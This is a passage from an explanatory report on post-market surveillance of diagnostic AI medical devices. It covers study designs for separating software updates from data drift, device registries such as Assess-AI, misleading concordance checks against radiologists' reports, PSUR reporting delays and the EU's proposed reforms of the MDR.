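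The manufacturer could prevent this by freezing the software for two years, but hospitals in the study would then miss any improvements. The study would also end with a precise estimate for a version that other hospitals had stopped using.

Even separate figures for each version do not explain the decline, because the switch to version 3 coincided with a new group of patients, those seen in months 17 to 24. Those patients may have been harder to diagnose, or several hospitals may have bought new scanners. A single table of versions and dates cannot distinguish the effect of the update from the effect of drift.

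### Study designs and what they can show

*Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence* (Bralić, Bandić and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 publications on how to study high-risk and innovative devices. Randomised trials are the gold standard, but they are hard to run on products that keep changing, so manufacturers often rely on cohorts, registries and "bridging" studies that connect one version with the next. The table below covers five designs for a tool that changes after release.

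| Design | What it compares | Can it separate an update from drift? | Does it show the effect on care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-arm cohort | Current performance with a fixed minimum or an earlier figure | No | Only as a change over time |
| Both versions on the same patients | Old and new outputs for each patient | Yes | No |
| Silent running | Hidden outputs with later outcomes | Yes, if both versions run | No |
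| Stepped-wedge rollout | Hospitals that have the update with those still waiting | Yes, if drift affects all hospitals alike | Yes |
| Randomised switching | Weeks or patients that chance assigns to each version | Yes | Yes |

In a single-arm cohort, such as the two-year study above, the manufacturer follows one group of patients whose doctors use the tool. This design is cheap and can show that performance has fallen below an acceptable level, which may be enough reason to act. It cannot show why performance fell, so the manufacturer would not know whether going back to version 2 would help.

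The manufacturer can find out by running version 2 on the patients from months 17 to 24. Suppose it finds 164 of the 200, or 82%. Version 2 found 92% of patients in the previous eight months, so drift accounts for ten of the 19 percentage points lost. The update accounts for the other nine, because the new version found only 73% of the same patients. Going back to version 2 would recover less than half of the loss, and the manufacturer would still need to deal with the drift.

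Comparing versions on the same patients also gives a clearer answer from a given number of patients, because only those on whom the versions disagree affect the comparison. Suppose version 2 alone finds 24 patients and version 3 alone finds six. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that lopsided in favour of version 2 would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 studies. If the versions were instead tested on separate groups of 200 patients, with sensitivities of 82% and 73%, a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 60 studies. Comparing versions on the same patients requires running the old version on current patients, whereas the Fibresolve comparison used only stored cases.

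In silent running, the tool scores live patients but no clinician sees the results. A hospital can do this for several weeks before it switches on an update. In Scotland, a silent test would have revealed within days that Mia's standard threshold would recall almost half of the women screened, without sending any of them for unnecessary tests. But a silent test does not show how doctors will respond to the output.

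The silent version can also have an unfair advantage if the visible one changes outcomes. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis. The new version flags 80 of them, and doctors see its alerts. The old version runs silently and also flags 80, including 70 of the same patients. Early treatment prevents sepsis in half of the patients the new version flags, so only 60 patients have sepsis in their records. The new version flagged 40 of those 60 and the old version 45, so their apparent sensitivities are 67% and 75%, although each version flagged 80% of the patients who were heading for sepsis. A manufacturer that ignored this effect could reject a sound update.

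In a stepped-wedge rollout, every hospital eventually receives the update, but chance decides the order.

| Hospitals | January to March | April to June | July to September | October to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old | New | New | New |
| Group B | Old | Old | New | New |
| Group C | Old | Old | Old | New |

If a new virus changes the mix of patients everywhere in July, the effect will also appear in group C, which still has the old version. Researchers can subtract that effect from the change in groups A and B. Because doctors see the outputs, the study can measure whether patients get treatment sooner or avoid unnecessary tests. Hospitals must get the update in random order, since keen hospitals with more staff would otherwise go first and make the update look better than it is.

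A stepped-wedge study, like any design that randomises whole hospitals, needs more patients than one that randomises individuals. It also takes time, so releasing version 4 in August would disrupt the schedule above. After October no hospital still has the old version, so the design cannot help with later drift. The design is practical for a manufacturer that already releases updates to a few hospitals at a time, which would have to change only how it chooses the order.

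Randomised switching between a tool's old and new versions gives the most direct comparison. A hospital could draw lots each Monday to decide which version to run that week. Over a year, both versions would be used with similar patients, scanners and staff. Switching by week means doctors don't have to work with two versions on the same day, but their habits carry over. A doctor who has learned to distrust one version's alerts may ignore the other's.

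The ethical objection to withholding alerts is much weaker here, because every patient gets a version that has passed its tests and it is usually unclear which version is better. A hospital could use the same design to compare the tool with no tool and see whether its benefit has lasted, but for something like a sepsis alarm the objection would then apply in full.

### Repairing the protocol

A PMCF study of a changing tool should treat the version that produced each patient's result, not the product name, as the exposure (the factor whose effect is being studied). Identifiers already used in Europe could record that version. Under MDCG's *UDI Assignment to Medical Device Software* (2018), software with a new or modified algorithm needs a new device identifier (UDI-DI), while minor revisions such as bug fixes and security patches need only a new production identifier (UDI-PI).

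The PMCF plan template, however, identifies the device by its Basic UDI-DI, a broader code that groups software with the same intended purpose, risk class and essential design. Versions 1, 2 and 3 in the example could all share the same code. The template has room to list variants and configurations, but a manufacturer could fill in every field and still pool the data from all its versions.

Even a precise device identifier does not record the alert threshold a hospital has chosen, the software on its scanner, or whether the tool fell back on an older model, as Fibresolve sometimes did. In the Scottish mammography study, the scanner software fully explained the result. The tool should store all three details with each output.

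If the study records which version was used for each patient, investigators can evaluate each version separately, for example by testing whether version 3, at its released threshold, finds at least 80% of patients with the disease. However, each version then has fewer patients. A manufacturer that updates every four months may never get the 253 diseased patients per version that it needs to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%.

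Bayesian designs, which Bralić and colleagues found prominent in the literature, offer a partial remedy by borrowing data from earlier versions. For example, the analysis might count each of version 2's 200 patients as a quarter of a patient. That adds 46 found out of 50 to version 3's 146 out of 200, raising the estimate for version 3 from 73% to 77%. The extra data stabilize the estimate but make a real decline look smaller. Running the old version on the new version's patients avoids this problem and is usually the better use of effort.

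The protocol also needs interim looks, which are analyses at set points before the study ends. Dolin and colleagues recommend these sequential looks to reduce the number of verified outcomes needed. In the example, the manufacturer could check version 3 after its first 50 patients with the disease and raise an alarm if the tool had found 39 or fewer. If true sensitivity were still 90%, the chance of a false alarm would be under 1%. If it had fallen to 70%, the chance of an alarm would be 92%. A fall to 85% would trigger the alarm only 12% of the time, so detecting smaller declines would have to wait for later looks.

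Analyzing the data five times, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, keeps the total chance of a false alarm to 5% at most. Drug trials often make the early analyses much stricter than the later ones, to avoid stopping too soon for a benefit that may be due to chance. A study designed to detect harm has reason to be less strict at the start, because a bad update does more damage the longer it stays in use.

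An alarm is useful only if someone has agreed how to respond to it. The MDR requires manufacturers to act when PMCF shows a need, but does not define what counts as a need. For the example above, a manufacturer and its hospitals might agree on the following rules.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Version 3 finds 39 or fewer of its first 50 patients, and version 2 does clearly better on the same patients | Return to version 2 |
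| Both versions do badly on the same patients | Suspend the tool or require a second reader while looking for the drift |
| The interval for version 3 includes 80% | Keep it, and verify more patients |
| The whole interval lies above 80% | Release version 3 to the remaining hospitals |

The UK regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on 11 February 2026 on medical AI that changes after release. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, people from industry, the NHS, universities and regulators worked through three real products: a tool that summarises patient records with a language model, one that triages skin lesions in pharmacies, and one that helps identify inherited eye diseases. They concluded that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) should define when to return to an earlier version and how to tell users. They also warned that returning to work without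 AI may be unrealistic once a hospital has changed its staffing and routines around the tool.

The delegates thought that manufacturers should not make a change under a PCCP if they cannot adequately monitor its effect, and wanted them to track the combined effect of small updates. They did not settle whether performance falling below a preset threshold should let a manufacturer start a planned update without asking the regulator again. This matters because a follow-up study can detect a decline well before anyone has permission to fix it.

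The skin tool showed why the protocol should require results for subgroups, because UK datasets contain few images of darker skin and an average can hide worse results for those patients. The eye tool would have few patients because inherited eye diseases are rare, and genetic confirmation can take a long time, so interim analyses would be few and far apart. The workshop was a discussion rather than an experiment, and its report is not MHRA policy, but it is useful evidence that experienced manufacturers and regulators do not yet know how to connect surveillance with planned updates.

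### What happens in practice

Many device makers do not meet the basic duty to plan. The Dutch health inspectorate visited 13 manufacturers in 2023 and 2024 and found shortcomings in surveillance at all of them, and nearly half had no plan (Potočnik and Fujs, 2025, *Navigating uncharted waters*). The Swiss regulator inspected 27 manufacturers and found inadequate documentation at 19.

These inspections covered Class I devices. Most diagnostic AI is in a higher class and needs a notified body's review, so its manufacturers may do better. No comparable evidence existed for Class III devices when Potočnik and Fujs wrote.

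Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools included a surveillance plan. US law generally does not require one, and a company may have a plan that its public documents do not mention, so the share of tools monitored in some way may be higher. Hospitals and patients cannot check unpublished plans.

Hospitals are not well prepared to help with follow-up studies. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, 29% of respondents who used AI devices said they were familiar with the MDR and its surveillance rules, compared with 10% of those who did not use them. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) sets out the society's response. Fourteen experts voted in two rounds on 13 draft recommendations, 12 of which reached the required 75% agreement.

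The recommendations are practical:

- The manufacturer should publish baseline accuracy with confidence intervals on a platform that radiologists can see.
- It should review performance every 6 to 12 months and present the results to hospitals.
- Departments should collect data through a semi-automated system with dedicated staff, so that reporting does not depend on the goodwill of individual doctors.
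- Different manufacturers' monitoring systems should work together, because a department may use many tools.

A baseline accuracy with a confidence interval would have helped at the University of Michigan, where nobody outside Epic could easily tell what accuracy to expect from the sepsis model. But none of the 12 recommendations requires reporting the software version with each result, and none says how large a decline should lead to action. Regular reviews may also have too little data. With reviews every six to twelve months, a clinic that sees five patients with the disease each month would have only 30 to 60 of them at each review. Only pooled results from several hospitals would reveal a modest fall in accuracy, but pooling hides a fault at one site.

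Potočnik and Fujs go further and suggest that a monitoring system should flag data drift as soon as it is statistically significant. In a large hospital network, this would cause constant alarms about trivial changes, so a limit based on clinical harm, like the 80% minimum in the example, would be more useful.

### The case for proportionate follow-up

Manufacturers object that heavier requirements would do more harm than good. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the MDR, accepts much of this argument. It describes several requirements as disproportionate to the risks and warns that companies may withdraw products or delay new ones. About 90% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* reports that the proposal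 was still open to changes in September 2026.

The record of AI devices seems to support a light approach. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices had reports of adverse events after release and 5.8% were recalled, both lower rates than for other devices that came through 510(k). A study can also be wasteful. According to RAPS (2024), Kearney, speaking about common problems with PMCF, warned that companies should not run such studies merely to confirm what they already know.

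The low rates are weak evidence because they depend on someone noticing an individual failure. Babic and colleagues found that the FDA's incident reports do not cover the most significant risks of AI devices at all, including those from unrepresentative training data. Such reports are also not known to have uncovered any of the six clinical declines described earlier. In *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, Damkjær, Elkjær and colleagues (2025) note that critics make the opposite complaint about the rules, that device surveillance is too lenient compared with that of drugs.

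Kearney's point holds for a product that stays the same, but an AI tool's accuracy last year does not establish its accuracy today. The MDR requires surveillance that is "proportionate to the risk class and appropriate for the type of device". Risk class reflects how much harm an error could do, not how often the product or its patients change, so two Class IIa devices may need quite different follow-up.

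*AI specific post-market clinical follow-up endpoints* (Hovestadt, 2023), presented to an international forum of regulators on behalf of a manufacturers' association, lists declining performance and growing usability problems among the things a PMCF study of AI could measure.

Proportionate follow-up is reasonable if the effort depends on the change. After a security patch, rerunning stored cases to confirm that the outputs are identical may be enough. A retrained model needs a comparison with the old one on current patients with verified outcomes. A stepped-wedge or randomised study makes sense for an update that changes what doctors do, such as a new alert. Between updates, checking a small random sample of verified cases would help detect drift. Relying only on user feedback and literature searches would not be enough for any tool whose errors its users cannot see.

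Access to data is a more serious obstacle than the cost of analysis. Hovestadt's slides also mention limited access to clinical data as a problem. The manufacturer has the old version of the model, but the hospitals have the biopsy results, later diagnoses and records of deaths. A small company would have to negotiate with each hospital separately, and do so again for every new study.

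## Registries

Hospitals that join a registry agree to record the same facts about every eligible patient, so nobody has to negotiate for the data again with each new study. A manufacturer can use a registry in its PMCF plan, and regulators and researchers can use the same records to compare competing products. Registries have exposed harmful implants through such comparisons, but software lacks some of the features that made those implants easy to track.

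### Device, procedure and disease registries

A device registry covers everyone who receives a particular kind of device, such as an artificial hip. A procedure registry covers everyone who has a particular operation or test, whichever products the doctors used. A disease registry covers everyone with a particular diagnosis, and many countries have one for cancer.

A device registry that holds only an AI tool's alerts cannot contain the patients the tool missed. A disease registry contains those patients once they are diagnosed, but it is unlikely to show whether an AI tool had examined them earlier. Measuring a tool's sensitivity requires both its results and the patients' diagnoses.

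### Two implants that registries caught

Australia's national joint registry records the make and model of the hips and knees that surgeons implant, and any later operation to replace them. In 2007 it reported that patients with the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip made by Johnson & Johnson's DePuy, needed repeat surgery more often than expected. Five years after a total hip replacement, surgeons had reoperated on about 9% of patients with the ASR and about 3% of those with other hips. DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia in December 2009 and worldwide in August 2010, by which time about 93,000 patients had received one. The worldwide recall came almost three years after the registry's warning, so most of the delay was in responding to the problem rather than detecting it.

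The American case concerns Mynx, a plug that seals the artery in the groin after doctors have used it to reach and open a blocked heart artery. Some doctors already suspected that Mynx caused extra complications. Researchers tested the suspicion with CathPCI, a procedure registry covering about 90% of these heart procedures in the United States, and with monitoring software called DELTA (Data Extraction and Longitudinal Trend Analysis). Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, in *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, describe how it worked:

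1. Every three months, DELTA received new records from the registry.
2. It matched each Mynx patient with a patient who had received a different closure device within six months and had been about equally likely to get Mynx, judging by 15 characteristics such as age, diabetes and kidney function.
3. It compared how many patients in each group had bleeding or another vascular complication before leaving hospital.
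4. It raised an alert if the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero, after a correction for the repeated checks.

In *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017) used a registry to monitor 73,124 patients who received Mynx, a vascular closure device, between January 2011 and September 2013. Complications occurred in 1.2% of them and in 0.8% of matched patients who received other closure devices. The first alerts came within 12 months, and a separate sample of 48,992 patients from 2014 and 2015 confirmed them all.

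Majithia and colleagues then added older records, starting in July 2009, and reran the surveillance. This gave them 109,857 Mynx patients at 1,479 centres, and the alert came in the third quarter of 2010, a year earlier than in the first study. No single hospital could have noticed the problem, because the average centre used Mynx on 74 patients in just over four years and would have expected 0.9 complications with Mynx and 0.5 with another device.

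The paper estimates that a recall at the first alert might have avoided between 952 and 1,035 complications, which looks too high. Patients would still have needed another closure device, with a complication rate of 0.73% instead of 1.20%. At that difference, all 109,857 patients had only about 516 extra complications. The estimate seems to count every complication after the alert, including those that would have happened with another device.

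### Which of these conditions hold for software

An implant has a model number and stays the same after surgery. An AI tool may have a new version by next month, or the same version with a different alert threshold. Majithia and colleagues grouped closure devices with the same mechanism into "device families" to gain statistical power. Grouping an AI tool's versions this way would be a mistake, as the two-year PMCF study example showed.

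Surgeons record each device they implant, but an AI tool may process thousands of scans a month, and a hospital may keep only the alerts or only the radiologist's report. If it deletes the results for scans with no alert, nobody can later tell whether the tool missed a cancer, failed to run or never received the scan.

A repeat hip operation has a date and an obvious connection to the hip implant. The Mynx complications appeared within days, before patients went home, so a registry that follows patients only until discharge could detect them. Such a registry would miss a lung nodule that a tool overlooks and that may be diagnosed two years later at another hospital.

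The Mynx study also depended on patients who had the same procedure with a competing device. A hospital usually runs one AI tool on every suitable scan, so comparing two tools means comparing two sets of hospitals, with different patients and scanners. Matching patients by age and illness removes only some of these differences. A registry can make a better comparison if many hospitals install the same update on different dates, as in a stepped-wedge rollout.

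Unlike an implant, software can automatically record every use, so staff need not fill in a form and thousands of cases can accumulate quickly.

### The minimum record

A registry for AI needs to record at least eight items for each use. The example in the table is a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans.

| Item | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Product and device identifier | Results from different products get mixed |
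| Version | Model version and alert threshold | An average of old and new versions hides a bad update |
| Input source | Scanner model, its software and the scan settings | A scanner upgrade looks like a fault in the tool |
| Output | Score and alert status for every scan, including failed runs | Nobody can count missed cases |
| Clinician's action | What the radiologist reported, and whether they had already seen the output | Nobody can tell an independent opinion from a copied one |
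| Verified outcome | Later diagnosis, with its date and method | The clinician's opinion is the only check |
| Site | Hospital and department | A fault at one hospital disappears in the total |
| Patient group | Age, sex and other traits relevant to the disease | Worse results for one group go unseen |

Hospitals can collect most of these items automatically. The clinician's action and the verified outcome take more work because they are stored in other systems, and the outcome may not exist for months.

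### Assess-AI

The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body for radiologists, launched Assess-AI in late 2024, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. It is the first national American registry for monitoring imaging AI in use. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain the process:

1. A hospital installs software that sends the registry the AI result, details of the scan, the patient's demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. The hospital removes identifying information first, apart from the date of the scan.
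2. A commercial language model reads the report and answers a fixed question, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the brain.
3. The registry compares that answer with the tool's result. The two are either concordant or discordant.
4. The hospital receives its concordance rate, with comparisons to national figures and to similar hospitals.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) lists 12 uses that the registry supports, including detecting brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and neck fractures. The ACR calls the language model's answer a "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist checks it. When the medical AI and the language model disagree, staff can trace the case back to the original scans on the hospital's own network to find out which was wrong.

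Assess-AI covers much of the minimum record. Hospitals can use it to follow a tool's versions and filter results by scanner and scanner software, as Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026) explain in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*. The same information solved the Scottish mammography case, although the paper's example of a scanner upgrade is hypothetical. Hospitals submit four kinds of data, which do not include a later verified diagnosis.

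An undated Radiology Business article counted only four health systems fully live in Assess-AI, the American College of Radiology (ACR) registry, with dozens more preparing to join. It also counted 22 health systems, with 965 facilities, in ARCH-AI, the ACR's recognition scheme for departments that use AI responsibly. Recognised departments must register for Assess-AI, according to the ACR's *Site Attestation Information*, so participation in the registry has probably grown. A full accreditation programme will start with 10 pilot sites in early 2027 and assess continuous performance monitoring, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). Registry fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and locations, plus $500 for organisations new to the ACR's registries.

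The registry's main publication is a 2026 article in the ACR's journal about its technical design. The ACR's summary of the article describes the infrastructure and dashboards but gives no results for any tool. Hospitals also cannot see each other's figures. The Australian joint registry, by contrast, publicly names the implants that do badly, so even surgeons who contributed no data can avoid them.

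The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes a chart that hospitals could easily misread. The chart shows a hospital's concordance rate as a single point beside the national rate with its 95% confidence interval. If the national rate is 94.5%, based on 100,000 scans, the interval runs from about 94.4% to 94.6%. A hospital with 500 scans and a typical tool would fall outside that interval by chance more than four times in five. The hospital needs an interval around its own rate, which in this case would extend about two percentage points either side.

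### When the tool and the radiologist make the same mistake

Comparing AI results with radiologists' reports is a common way to monitor a tool because it is simple. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found hospitals doing this by hand, while ten participants were not monitoring AI at all. Assess-AI automates the comparison, but radiologists' reports are an imperfect standard.

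A language model that reads radiology reports for a registry can misread them. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used nine language models to read the conclusions of 29,766 head CT reports to check a triage tool. The best two had an AUROC of 0.78. Other tests have found much closer agreement with human readers, so the result probably depends on the prompt and the mix of reports. If a language model misread 3% of reports, a tool that always matched the radiologist would still show a concordance rate of only 97%. Replacing the language model could therefore change every hospital's rate in the same month.

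The more serious problem is that the radiologist may have followed the tool. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* assessed a nodule detector on 650 scans and took the radiologists' findings from their reports, all written when they could see the tool's results. If the tool missed a nodule and the radiologist, reassured, missed it too, the two would agree.

A hypothetical hospital scans the heads of 10,000 patients a year, 1,000 of whom have bleeding in the brain. In the first year, radiologists read every scan independently and correctly. By the second year, the AI tool has become worse, and radiologists rely on it so much that they overlook half of the bleeds it misses.

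| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the tool finds | 900 | 800 |
| Bleeds the tool misses and the radiologist reports | 100 | 100 |
| Bleeds that both miss | 0 | 100 |
| False alarms that the radiologist rejects | 450 | 450 |
| Concordance between tool and report | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Sensitivity, judged by the reports | 90% | 89% |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 80% |

The tool misses twice as many bleeds in the second year, but its concordance rate is the same. Staff who review the discordant cases will see 550 in each year, but not the 100 patients whose bleeding went unreported, who are in the most danger.

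Half is a deliberately high figure, since radiologists would probably still notice most large bleeds, and a triage tool that only moves urgent scans up the queue may influence them less than one that marks the image. But even with fully independent radiologists, the concordance rate in the second year would drop only to 93.5%, because nine in ten scans show no bleeding and the tool handles those as well as before. A hospital should also calculate concordance separately for scans where the report mentions bleeding. With independent radiologists, that rate would show the full fall from 90% to 80%.

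The comparison can also understate a tool's accuracy. If the tool finds a small bleed that the radiologist overlooks, the registry records a discordant case, which looks like a false alarm unless someone rechecks the scan.

Tools that draft the whole report make the problem worse, because the radiologist edits the tool's text. If the radiologist leaves a draft unchanged, the draft may have been correct, or the radiologist may have barely read it. In July 2026 the American College of Radiology said it was working to add these tools to Assess-AI.

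A British project, described by Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used a simulation to test a system that tracks the quality of a tool's input data, the distribution of its outputs and its agreement with clinicians. The system is federated, so hospitals can keep their patient data on their own computers. The input and output checks do not depend on the radiologist's opinion, and a falling alert rate might have given the hospital in the table a clue that something was wrong.

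Three additions would make a registry like Assess-AI much less likely to give misleading results. It could record whether the radiologist had opened the tool's result before writing the report, and calculate agreement separately for cases where they had not. It could also ask radiologists who cannot see either result to reread a random sample of scans on which the tool and the report agreed that there was no bleeding. In the second year of the example there are 8,650 such scans, including the 100 shared misses. A sample of 300 would typically contain three or four of these misses, with about a 3% chance of containing none.

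The third addition is a link to later diagnoses, which is the main thing the joint registry has and Assess-AI lacks. For a cancer tool, a national cancer registry could supply them. A tumour that both the tool and the radiologist missed would appear there when another doctor found it, perhaps at a different hospital. The link would require matching patients across the two registries. Assess-AI removes identifying details, which makes hospitals more willing to take part but hinders this matching. A trusted third party could hold the key that links the records, or each hospital could do the matching itself and send back only the outcome.

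## Periodic safety update reports

Article 86 of the MDR requires manufacturers of Class IIa, IIb and III devices to report what they learn from PMCF studies, registries and their own complaints files in a periodic safety update report (PSUR) for each device. Manufacturers of Class I devices write a simpler surveillance report.

### What goes into the report and who reads it

In a PSUR the manufacturer summarises its surveillance data and describes any preventive or corrective action and the reasons for it. It must also report its conclusion on the balance of benefit and risk, the main findings of its PMCF, the volume of sales, and the estimated number and characteristics of the patients the device reaches.

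| Type of device | Update due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Class III, and implants in Class IIb | At least every year | The notified body, through the EU database Eudamed, where it adds its own evaluation |
| Other Class IIb devices | At least every year | The notified body, and national authorities if they ask |
| Class IIa devices other than implants | When necessary, and at least every two years | The notified body, and national authorities if they ask |

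Most AI tools are in the last two rows. Article 86 does not require the manufacturer to share the report with the hospitals that use the tool.

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR)* (MDCG 2022-21, 2022) advises manufacturers to include a "clear and bold statement" on whether the balance of benefit and risk has improved, worsened or stayed the same. It also advises them to describe weaknesses in the data, such as biased feedback, and consider whether a meaningful conclusion is still possible.

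This recorded judgement is the PSUR's best feature. A company can collect complaints for years without deciding what they mean, but to finish the report it must state whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. If the tool later proves to have been failing, an inspector can compare that statement with the data the company held at the time. However, a company can write that the balance is "unchanged" whether or not it has measured its tool's accuracy.

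### What the standard tables count

The guidance offers eight model tables. The table below groups them by content.

| Contents | What they could reveal about an AI tool |
|---|---|
| Sales by region and year | How fast use is growing |
| Size and characteristics of the patient population (two tables) | A change in the mix of patients, which is a possible sign of covariate drift |
| Serious incidents by type of problem, cause and effect on health (three tables) | Faults that someone noticed, linked to the tool and reported |
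| Safety actions in the field, such as recalls | Problems the manufacturer already knows about |
| Other preventive and corrective actions | Problems the manufacturer already knows about |

None of the eight tables that the Medical Device Coordination Group gives as examples has a place for sensitivity, specificity or calibration. A manufacturer may add a table for accuracy, or describe accuracy in the section on post-market clinical follow-up (PMCF) findings. A manufacturer that fills in only the eight tables could miss a large decline. Suppose 40 hospitals use a tool that detects bleeding in the brain, and one scan in ten shows a bleed. If the tool's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80% between two reports, the number of bleeds it misses per 1,000 scans rises from 10 to 20.

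| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Bleeds the tool misses | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Serious incidents reported | 4 | 6 |
| Complaints | 30 | 40 |
| Serious incidents per 100,000 scans | 4 | 3 |
| Complaints per 100,000 scans | 30 | 20 |
| Missed bleeds per 100,000 scans | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The PSUR would show rising use and falling rates of incidents and complaints, even though the rate of missed bleeds had doubled. Radiologists caught most of the misses themselves and complained less often as they got used to them.

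The choice of denominator can also change the direction of a trend. Serious incidents per hospital rose by half, from 0.10 to 0.15, while serious incidents per scan fell by a quarter. The guidance lets manufacturers count units sold, active installations or episodes of use, if they do so consistently. For software, only episodes of use makes much sense, because one installation may process a hundred scans a month and another ten thousand.

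The data can also mix software versions, because manufacturers break it down by Basic UDI-DI, a broad product code that several versions of a tool can share. Manufacturers should explain any changes to the device since the last report, and the guidance advises separate figures when the devices under one code have changed. A strict notified body might apply that advice to new software versions, but the wording concerns combinations of devices and does not mention software releases.

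### How long a decline waits for a report

Suppose a tool's accuracy drops at a random moment and stays low. On a yearly cycle, the reporting period ends six months later on average. If the manufacturer then takes three months to prepare the report, the average wait for it is nine months.

| | Yearly cycle | Two-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait until the period ends | 6 months | 12 months |
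| Preparation (assumed) | 3 months | 3 months |
| Average total | 9 months | 15 months |
| Shortest and longest total | 3 and 15 months | 3 and 27 months |

Nine months is optimistic because it assumes that the report reveals every decline, even one that began a week before the period ended. Most PSURs would contain an average for the whole period, which dilutes a recent change. If sensitivity falls by five percentage points for two months and then recovers, the average falls by about 0.8 points in a one-year report (5 × 2 ÷ 12) and about 0.4 points in a two-year report.

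Averaging over the whole year also makes the decline harder to detect, even though it includes more patients. If a manufacturer sees 253 patients with the disease in those two months and tests those months separately, it has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%. Over the whole year it would see about 1,518 such patients, but it would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the 0.8-point fall in the average, because the decline did not affect the other ten months.

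A lasting decline eventually shows up in the average, but later than the table suggests. If the manufacturer investigates only when the average for the period has dropped by 2.5 points, a lasting five-point decline has to affect at least half of the period. One that begins in the second half of the year is not caught until the following year's report. This rule raises the average wait to 15 months on a yearly cycle and 27 months on a two-year cycle.

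The notified body then has to evaluate the report, but for most AI tools it has no fixed date for doing so. It might not look at the report until its next annual audit, which would add a delay of up to a year.

### Trend reporting

Article 88 of the MDR requires faster reporting of some trends. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may lead to unacceptable risks. The law does not set a percentage threshold. Each manufacturer specifies the method and observation period in its surveillance plan and compares the results with the rate it had foreseen.

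Suppose a manufacturer expects ten complaints a month about missed findings and treats 16 or more as a significant increase. Chance alone would produce that many in about 5% of months. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%, misses would increase by half, and complaints might rise in proportion to 15 a month. The manufacturer would then have a 43% chance of reaching 16 complaints in any given month, and an 82% chance of doing so within three months. This rule would probably detect the problem much sooner than a PSUR, but it would also raise at least one false alarm in 45% of years.

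The method fails when complaints are rare. If the manufacturer expects one complaint a month, the alert threshold has to be four to keep false alarms below 5%. If the expected rate rose to 1.5 a month, the count would reach four in only 7% of months, so the average wait for an alert would be about 15 months. And if radiologists correct the tool's errors without complaining, the count will not rise at all.

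Manufacturers could avoid this weakness by counting verified misses in their follow-up data instead of complaints. The MDR's definition of an incident includes any "deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device", so a manufacturer could treat each verified miss as an incident, set the foreseeable rate from the accuracy in its instructions for use, and test for an increase every month. Trend reporting would then monitor accuracy. However, Article 88 leaves that choice to the manufacturer, and a company that never verifies outcomes will have no verified misses to count. The Medical Device Coordination Group's 2022 guidance doesn't help, because it postponed the details of trend data in PSURs until the group had adopted separate guidance on trend reporting.

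### Article 72 of the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act comes closer to requiring manufacturers to look for drift. Providers of high-risk AI systems must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. They must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy. A device manufacturer may build this work into its existing surveillance under the MDR instead of monitoring separately under each law.

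Unlike a PSUR, monitoring under Article 72 has no reporting cycle, so a provider could check its tool every week or once a year. The article does not specify how often to measure accuracy, how many verified cases to collect or how large a decline matters. The provider also usually sets the accuracy level that defines compliance. If it concludes that its system no longer complies, it must correct, withdraw or disable the system and inform the hospitals.

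The article also depends on data that "may be provided by deployers", in this case hospitals, which do not have to give manufacturers verified diagnoses. The Act's rules on reporting serious incidents add little for medical devices, because manufacturers already report harm to health under the MDR and need to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the Act.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The Act's rules for AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from August 2027, but the spring 2026 agreement postponed them.

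### The reform debate

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed many changes to the MDR, including less frequent PSURs. The table shows those that would affect the surveillance of a typical AI tool.

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| PSUR, Classes IIb and III | At least every year | In the first year after certification, then every two years, or when the balance of benefit and risk changes significantly |
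| PSUR, Class IIa | At least every two years | When necessary |
| General deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 30 days |
| Corrective action after surveillance | The manufacturer informs the authorities | The manufacturer informs them if they ask |
| Notified body's audits | Every year | Every two years if there are no safety concerns |
| Certificate | Expires after five years at most | No expiry in most cases, with periodic reviews |

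Under the same assumptions, the average wait for a Class IIb tool would rise from nine to 15 months after the first year. For a Class IIa tool, it would have no upper limit. The condition about a significant change would not help much with drift, since the manufacturer has to discover the change before it knows a new report is due. The proposal would also put some software in lower risk classes, and a tool that moved from Class IIa to Class I would no longer need a PSUR.

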